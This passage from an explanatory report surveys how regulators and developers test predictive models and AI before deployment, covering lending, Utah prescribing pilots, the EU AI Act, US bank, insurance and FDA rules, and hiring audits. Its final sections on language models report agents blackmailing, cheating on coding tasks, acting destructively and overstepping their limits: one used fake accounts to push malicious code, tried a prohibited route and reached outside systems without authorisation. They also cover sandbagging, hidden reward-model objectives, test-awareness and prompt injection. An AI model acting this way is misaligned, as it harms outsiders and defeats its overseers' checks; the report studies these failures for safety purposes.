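2. They reproduce the fault in older records whose outcomes they know. If age is now missing for 60% of people, they delete it from 60% of the older records and fill the blanks the way the live system does.
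3. They reweight the older records to match the current mix of people, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect.
4. They run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The result is a stress test whose scenario comes from last week's data, so nobody has to guess it in advance. Engineers can also rerun the test with one fault removed to estimate how much repairing it would help.

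The researchers tested the method by adding faults to real datasets, including one of loans from the American company LendingClub. When the faults changed how the inputs were calculated, assuming no change misjudged the model's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on average. Ordinary reweighting was off by 2.8 points and the new method by 1.4. When the faults made data go missing, the new method did only slightly better than reweighting, at 1.5 points against 1.8. It also did slightly worse than assuming no change when the researchers measured performance by the F1 score. The gain for a lender would therefore depend on the kind of fault and the performance measure it cares about.

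A simulated twelve-week run of the subscriber model, with five added faults, tested the method. In week 6, a failed lookup affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. The method identified a much more serious mistake, in how the system recorded payment methods, as the most valuable repair. In week 8, the share of users who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply. The method missed this completely, and the true outcomes became available only after 37 days.

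The researchers don't know what caused the week 8 drop. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics behave as they did before, and a recession could break that assumption for a lender. The main tests also assumed that engineers had identified every fault, and the estimates got worse when some faults went unnoticed. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a live system. The experiments measured overall performance, so a lender would have to repeat the calculation for each group to watch for disparities.

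### Utah's first prescribing pilot

Utah lets companies test medical AI for a limited time under exemptions from some state rules. In January 2026, Doctronic started a pilot there in which AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited the pilot to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control.

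Before launch, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure came from 500 urgent care cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug, so the test was weak evidence about prescription renewals.

In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended and complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. In the early results, clinicians agreed with most of the renewal recommendations.

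The live pilot also turned up problems. The monitoring notes on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page list incidents that the state rated from no risk to minor-to-moderate, and weaknesses that outside testers had reported. The state considers it too early for firm conclusions. Nobody ran the urgent care test and the live review on the same cases, so the pilot can't show which method finds more faults for the money. But it gives the state information about real renewals that the 99% figure could not.

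### Loosening review in stages

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah that goes further, because its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. It can't treat severe acne, and only adults can use it.

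The restricted list works like the ban in the lending example. It takes little effort to check and limits how much harm a mistake can do. The company also tested the system beforehand. Its chief medical advisor told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the tests covered more than 10,000 cases. The company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

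Review then loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which cites the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. ABC News reports a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports weekly samples.

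The first stage combines the strengths of both approaches, because physicians see real patients' cases and can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

One hundred patients is a small sample for this decision. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, and each patient gets one prescription, the AI would still reach the 95% target about 6% of the time by chance. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would miss the target about 21% of the time. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. With no events among 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Another Utah pilot, for renewals, has a stricter standard of over 98% agreement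 on the first 250 cases and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

The physicians' agreement with the AI may also overstate the quality of its proposals. Physicians reviewing a proposal may accept a treatment they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The company's chief medical advisor is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so the reviewers are not fully independent of the company.

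Critics object most to the last stage. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns of designs in which "human review becomes episodic rather than continuous". With a 10% sample, a wrong prescription that causes no complaint has a one-in-ten chance of review. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because patients can see whether their skin is improving, have weekly check-ins, and can message a physician at any time. A refused loan applicant has no comparable way to discover that the model was wrong, so a lender would need a larger sample and some way to check its refusals.

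The state has also kept the threat of later penalties. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company, Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. It must also monitor its own system, and it can share de-identified patient data with state-vetted outside auditors. KSL reports that the company sends the state monthly figures on patients and outcomes. Liability will deter carelessness only as far as the company can afford to pay, which is a good reason to keep advance approval for more dangerous drugs. Nolla's clinicians, not its AI, already handle any treatment that isn't topical.

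## What do laws and regulators require before deployment?

Utah had to agree to Nolla's pilot before the company's AI could issue a prescription. Most firms face weaker requirements. In lending, hiring and government, the organisation that wants to use a model usually examines it or hires an auditor to do so, and regulators look at the results later, if at all. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

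| Regime | Who examines before deployment | Explanations or stress tests | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, credit and hiring | The developer itself, from December 2027 | Tests against limits the developer sets | The developer must fix it before release; fines are possible later |
| US bank guidance | The bank's own reviewers | Either, at the bank's choice | The bank decides |
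| US insurance pricing | State regulators, in states with prior approval | Variable importance and similar evidence | The insurer can't use the rates |
| US medical AI | The Food and Drug Administration | Performance tests | The company can't sell the device |
| New York City hiring tools | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor | A comparison between groups | The employer must publish the result, but may use the tool |
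| Canadian federal government | The department itself, with outside reviewers for riskier systems | A questionnaire and checks for bias | The department has to manage the risk |
| UK live testing | The firm, with advice from the regulator | Tests agreed for each project | No formal consequence |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. Before releasing such a system, its developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* gives two routes. In the first, internal control, the developer assesses itself. In the second, a notified body (an outside organisation authorised by a government for this work) reviews the developer's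 documents and quality management.

The European Union (2024) required internal control for almost everything on the list, including credit and hiring. The exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. According to VDE, a German engineering association, developers of these systems can use internal control only if they have applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Medical devices and other regulated products go through the assessments that their own safety laws require.

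The Act requires the developer to test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The data must represent the people and places the system is meant for, and the developer must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. A lender that followed these rules properly would have a good chance of finding a gap like the one Black and colleagues found when they moved models from Suffolk County to rural areas. But the Act doesn't say how large a gap is acceptable, so a developer can set a lenient threshold. It also doesn't require any particular explanation tool. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the AI's role, but only after the decision.

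National authorities can later demand the developer's documents and data, and sometimes its source code. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The rules apply before deployment, but most official scrutiny will come afterwards.

None of this applies to lenders yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The European Commission explained that countries were late in naming authorities and assessment bodies, and that the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow did not exist. The recitals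 published by the Council of the EU also cite the late standards.

So there is no record of how internal control works for credit models. A private firm's system already in use on the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that deploys a model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment by leaving the model unchanged, even if it needs updating. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator showed how badly an old default model can perform.

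### American bank supervision

In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the model risk guidance that American banks had followed since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks examine their own models. The reviewers should be expert, independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to get a model changed.

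This review, called validation, generally happens before a model's first use. If the bank urgently needs the model, it can use it first, with limits or closer monitoring. Reviewers assess whether the design makes sense. For models that are hard to assess theoretically, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. Reviewers also compare predictions with real outcomes, and developers may test the model on borrowers or periods left out of the training data. The bank can choose between explanation tools and tests.

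The guidance is not binding. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small minority of American banks. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, lists the older documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. That guide covered compliance with the law as well as the bank's safety.

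That withdrawal matters because the new guidance defines model risk as the possibility of "adverse financial consequences". A reviewer could follow it closely and still approve an accurate model with a wide gap between racial groups, unless the gap seemed likely to cost the bank money.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June, citing Reuters, that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

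The OCC (2026) then gave its own examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and includes testing, documentation and monitoring. The level of control depends on the harm a failure could do, so a simple program that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Ordinary credit models remain under the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework dates from 4 November and sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

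These documents describe what examiners may ask, but not how often examiners have made banks change their models. The findings of individual examinations are normally confidential.

### Does a discrimination stress test still have legal force?

A regulator can measure a gap between groups at any time, but it can act on the gap only if a law makes it relevant. The main federal rule for lenders, Regulation B, did so for nearly fifty years. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under that test, a lender could break the law through disparate impact, even without intending to discriminate.

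In January 2025, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that its examiners had found racial disparities in the results of credit card lenders' scoring models. Some of the models used more than a thousand inputs. The examiners used open-source software to look for less discriminatory versions of the models, and told the lenders to search for such versions themselves.

That approach has ended. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. The CFPB's new version of Regulation B, issued a year later and in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped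 using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Suppose a federal examiner now runs a credit card model on a test population and finds a gap of 20 percentage points between racial groups. The lender has broken the revised rule only if it used race or intended the gap, so the rule removes the legal basis for this test. The examiner could still change the race on an application to check whether the model uses race directly, which remains illegal, but that test is less informative because it misses proxies.

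The courts may overturn this rule. Two advocacy groups sued in May 2026, together with BLDS and SolasAI, which sell services for finding bias in credit models and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts appeals, possibly up to the Supreme Court, and says the CFPB's reading may well win there. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

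The test still applies under some other laws. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't alter the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

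Massachusetts has enforced its law against the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that its credit model harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest hadn't tested its models for disparate impact. National lenders therefore still have a reason to run discrimination stress tests, but the pressure comes from states and private plaintiffs.

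### Insurance rate filings

American insurers face requirements closer to real prior approval. State insurance departments review the prices of car and home insurance, and in some states an insurer can't use new rates until the department approves them. Other states let the insurer use new rates once it has filed them, or file them shortly after starting to use them. Regulators can therefore examine a pricing model before deployment in one state, but examine the same model late or not at all in another.

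When the rates depend on a predictive model, the department can ask how the model works. In 2020, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, published a white paper with a long list of questions for reviewers. The questions cover where the data came from, how the insurer chose its variables, and why each variable should be related to losses. Later additions cover models made of many decision trees. For these models, reviewers can request measures of variable importance and plots of how predictions change with an input. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the department can object, ask for changes or refuse the filing.

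Variable importance rankings can understate the influence of related inputs, such as several measures of driving behaviour, so reviewers can't rely on the rankings alone. A plausible explanation of why a variable predicts accidents also doesn't show that the model uses it that way.

State laws forbid "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates, but that traditionally means only price differences that expected costs don't justify. A model can meet that standard even if one racial group pays much more on average. Colorado went further with a 2021 law that addresses racial discrimination resulting from insurers' use of data and algorithms, and it has introduced detailed rules one type of insurance at a time. Reviewers' questions and insurers' answers are often partly confidential, so it is hard to tell how often variable importance has changed a decision.

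### Medical AI and planned updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines many medical AI products before sale. Its most common route, 510(k), requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Riskier or more novel products need more evidence. The company supplies test results, such as how often the software finds a disease that doctors have confirmed, and the FDA can ask for more. The company can't legally sell the product without authorisation.

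The FDA doesn't generally require an explanation tool, but explanations can determine whether it examines a product at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. But a list of influential inputs might satisfy a clinician and still be a poor guide to what the model would do for the next patient.

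Prior approval hasn't guaranteed thorough stress tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age group. Companies may have given the FDA more than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a tool usually can't see that extra information.

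Under this system, every significant change to a product could need a new submission. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a **predetermined change control plan** along with the product. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company that plans to retrain its pneumonia model for a new make of scanner could commit in advance to a test set from that scanner and a minimum accuracy. If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without a new submission. The plan doesn't cover the release if the model fails or if the company wants to make a different change.

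Under such a plan, the FDA approves a test for a model that doesn't exist yet, and the company runs the test. This is sensible given the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that retrained copies can fail in different ways, as long as the test data resemble data from the hospitals where the model will be used. Similarly, VDE explains that the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification unless the developer determined and documented the change beforehand.

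### New York, Canada and the United Kingdom

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer has to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths guideline by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, women's ratio is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

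An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, but the results may not hold for its own applicants.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and only 13 had posted the required notices to applicants. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

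The city has done little to check whether companies comply. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

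Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system, and they must publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review, fuller explanations and a human making the final decision. Departments must also check their data for unintended bias.

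The department answers the questions itself, and its planned safeguards can lower the score. A system with a raw score of 55% falls in the third level, where a human must make the final decision. If the department scores well enough on the questions about safeguards, the system's score falls by 15%, which moves it to the second level, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision. This can happen without any change to the model, and the department can complete the form without anyone having run the model on a test population.

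The UK's Financial Conduct Authority offers firms voluntary help through AI Live Testing. Firms whose systems are nearly ready, or already in limited use, discuss with the regulator and its technical partner how to test and monitor them. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and applications for a second opened in January 2026. Taking part doesn't give a firm official approval. The regulator learns how real systems behave, but the firms with the worst models are unlikely to volunteer.

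### What developers write when told to explain

Several of these regimes expect developers to turn a general duty into a useful document. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works with 194 graduate students, most of whom had some experience in data science or software engineering. Each spent about eight hours writing explanations of both a hypothetical device that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage and an individual result from it.

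In the first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy. Some got a single sentence calling for clear, plain-language explanations, while others also got a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose also varied, but neither the purpose nor the level of detail made much difference. Almost all the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the photograph, often with no indication of what the highlighting meant.

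In the second experiment, the other 70 participants got the detailed policy and were graded on whether they followed it. Compliance rose for most requirements, but only 47% gave a usable way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% properly described the personal data behind the result. The explanations remained hard to understand. The researchers judged that 88% of those written for patients in the first experiment required expertise in machine learning, as did 86% in the second. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the policy's standard of an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old.

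Grading did help with one fault, as participants more often explained how the device fitted into a patient's care. This was probably because the policy made them write about harms and how to address them, a specific requirement that seems to have worked better than a general call for clarity.

Nahar and colleagues also asked the first group of participants to assess their own compliance, and many claimed to have met requirements that they had plainly missed. Developers could make the same mistake under the AI Act's internal control, where their own assessment is often the only one before release.

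The students had no access to nurses, patients or compliance staff, which a medical company would have. The two experiments ran in different semesters, so they may have differed in more than grading. The researchers, rather than patients, judged whether the explanations were understandable. An explanation for a patient also serves a different purpose from one for a bank examiner, who may want the technical detail. The result is good evidence that a written duty isn't enough for developers without training, but it doesn't show that professional teams would do as badly.

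### Should regulators approve models in advance?

Supporters of strict prior approval can cite New York's experience. When a law lets firms decide whether it applies to them and relies on the public to complain, most firms can ignore it without anyone noticing. Under prior approval, an unapproved product is evidence of a violation. A regulator that has to approve the model can also require tests on a population it chooses, which would address the lenient thresholds that the AI Act permits. As the economic example showed, approval works even when a firm has too little money to be deterred by later penalties.

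The record of medical AI gives this argument some support. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised and found that 60 of them had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Better tests before sale might have caught some of these faults. But the recalls also show that FDA authorisation protects patients only as well as the tests behind it. The figures don't include faulty products that the process kept off the market.

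Opponents of prior approval argue that it costs too much. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act. The lower figure is almost 10% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €2 million and about 0.01% for one with sales of €2 billion. Many companies already have such a system and would pay less. But the AI Act mostly relies on self-assessment, so full prior approval would presumably cost more than the study estimated.

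The best evidence on delay comes from medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for American approval than later entrants. Small firms were less likely to be first. This fits the complaint that approval favours large companies, though small firms may also hold back for other reasons. Most of the devices were not AI, and a seven-month wait could also leave a lender with an out-of-date model.

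Lawmakers have responded by easing requirements for smaller firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes simpler documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones, and the American bank guidance is aimed at the largest banks. This reduces large firms' advantage, but a small lender's model can be just as unfair to the people it scores. Exempting models that affect few people or do little harm would be better than exempting small companies.

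Stern's study also suggests that publishing objective guidelines is a cheaper way to reduce delay. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell after the FDA published such guidelines for a type of device, so much of the wait may have come from uncertainty about what the regulator wanted. The EU had a similar problem when it reached the original deadline for high-risk systems without the standards that developers were supposed to meet. A regulator that wants prior approval for credit models should first publish its measures, tolerances and rules for planned updates.

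## Do these methods work for language models and AI agents?

Examiners can explain and stress-test language models and AI agents before release, but they have to adapt both methods. A credit model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a number. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes any text and produces more text, one word or word piece at a time. An AI agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as searching the web, running programs or sending emails.

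| | Credit model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test case | An applicant's record | A prompt or conversation | A task, often on a simulated computer |
| Result | A score | Text that somebody has to grade | A long series of actions |
| What an explainer describes | The inputs that affect the score | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
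| Can the test harm outsiders? | No | Rarely | Yes, if the agent can reach real systems |

SHAP and surrogate models work best with a list of inputs that mean the same thing for everyone, such as income. A prompt has no such list. These methods could show which words affected one answer, but those words may not appear in the next prompt.

Two prompts that mean the same thing can get different answers. The same prompt can also get different answers when it is run twice, because the system usually picks each word partly at random. An examiner therefore has to run each case many times and in several versions. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a company that runs ten million tasks a day would see about 1,000 harmful cases daily.

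The same language model may summarise résumés for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so a test designed for one use can miss faults that appear in the other.

### Equal quality scores, unequal interviews

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) gives four examples of systems that can pass a common bias test and still discriminate in use. Two of the co-authors, Gillis and Black, also worked on d-hacking.

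In the first example, a company wants a language model to summarise résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and made four copies of each, one each with a typical white, Black, Asian and Hispanic name. Five small language models summarised them. The researchers graded the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Each model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the best overall average, so a company might have chosen it and reported that it was fair.

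The researchers then had a larger model play the hiring manager. It rated each summary out of 10 and offered an interview to anyone who scored at least 9. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the interview rate was about 5 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black or Hispanic applicants, although the résumés were identical. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 percentage points.

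To check whether the simulated manager was reacting to the names themselves, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The largest gap fell from 5.2 points to 2.0, which suggests that most of the original gap came from the summaries.

These gaps are small for the sample size. With 250 résumés per group, 5.2 points is 13 interviews and 2.0 points is five. If the groups' results were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between the best- and worst-treated of the four. Using the same résumés for every group reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it, because the summaries and ratings were both partly random. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ROUGE could miss a gap than that Llama-2-7B is biased.

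ROUGE can miss a gap because it measures wording, while the manager responds to the impression a summary gives. In one pair from a third model, the summary for "Diego Hernandez" had a higher ROUGE score than the one for "John Harris", 0.42 against 0.33, but only Harris, whose summary was longer and more positive, got an interview. When Zollo and colleagues compared the summaries' length, tone and use of words such as "compassionate", Gemma-2-2B looked fairer than Llama-2-7B on every measure. An examiner should therefore test how the output affects the decision, or at least measure the features most likely to affect that decision.

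### Small changes that reverse a ranking

The other three examples concern offensive or demeaning output. Developers often look for it by red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. Zollo and colleagues had seven language models each write 1,000 hostile question templates, then put the questions to four chatbots and counted the toxic answers about women. Across the seven sets of questions, Llama3-8B was clearly the worst chatbot, but a tester who used only Mistral-7B's questions would have ranked it the best.

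The third example added ordinary conversation before the hostile question. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the question came first, but it was consistently more discriminatory after a few exchanges about mathematics or health.

In the fourth, the researchers varied a user-adjustable setting in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. At the lowest value they tried, images of women from four ethnic groups got similar scores for sexualised content. At higher values, the scores for Latina women rose steeply while the other groups' scores barely changed. A developer that tested only the lowest value would have missed this difference.

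All these models are old and small, so we can infer little about current products from their rankings. But the results depend on how the models are tested, which is still a problem for a regulator because a developer can choose the attacker, conversation length or settings that make its model look best. The regulator could make these choices itself and use several attackers, as Zollo and colleagues recommend. It would also have to keep the prompts confidential, as it would the people in a lending test, or developers could train on them.

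### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates thousands of numbers for every word. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers represent. To build a **probe**, they record the numbers for texts they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest statements, and train a simple formula to tell the two kinds apart. They can also train a second network, called a **sparse autoencoder**, to rewrite the numbers as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

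A sparse autoencoder, like a surrogate for a credit model, only approximates the original, and the names given to its features can be wrong. Researchers check a name by strengthening or suppressing the feature while the model runs and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern that researchers at the AI developer Anthropic found in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called "desperation". The pattern became stronger when a test put the model under pressure, and it made the model more likely to plan blackmail or cheat on a coding task. A monitor could use this pattern as a warning, whether or not the name is accurate.

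Anthropic also used interpretability to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. According to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. Bad behaviour then increased in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results were somewhat too favourable. This check requires access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

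A suspicious pattern is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

Researchers have tested whether explanations help a reviewer notice a fault in a language model. They plant a fault and ask people who don't know about it to investigate. The studies of credit models did not test whether explanations help in this way.

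In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a fault involving reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They taught it to exploit most of these errors and to conceal its aim. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

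Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim.

One team is too few to measure how much access matters. The search was also easier than usual because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. There might be no such documents for a fault that arose by accident.

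*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models, 14 kinds of planted behaviour and an AI agent as the auditor. The agent did best with tools that questioned the model without examining its internals. Some interpretability tools that worked well by themselves helped the agent much less, so a developer should test its tools together with the auditors who will use them.

Auditors can do badly when someone is trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which were made to do worse on tests than they could, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been made to underperform.

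### Tests by developers and governments

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a wide range of tests before deployment. It was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which examines whether a model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic has since built scenarios in which an agent might alter records or hide a change to a program. Each shows a specific way an agent can fail, so developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

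The choice of scenario affects the result as much as the choice of test population does in lending. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model failed 0.8% of the time in one set of tests of reckless behaviour. In another set, where testers supplied the beginning of the model's output, the model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do damage in ordinary work.

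The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before release. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test conditions are deliberately permissive: the models have internet access, and some safety filters are turned off. These conditions suit a test of what a model could do if misused, but they exaggerate how often the released product would do it.

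In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had none, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that behaves well nine times in a row could still misbehave in as many as 28% of runs.

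The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Anybody could already download the models, so the center didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked on. The results could inform buyers but came too late to affect the models' release.

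### When a test reaches outsiders

An AI agent acts during a test, so a mistake by the testers can affect people who have nothing to do with the test. By contrast, running a credit model on an applicant's record does not affect the applicant.

In the most serious run at AISI, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software developer unconnected to the exercise and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. The developer never accepted it, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. The exercise was part of the problem because, according to XenoSpectrum, some versions prohibited the route needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of ten runs with these instructions.

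Anthropic had already found similar cases, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

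Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. That incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million records, that found nothing else as serious.

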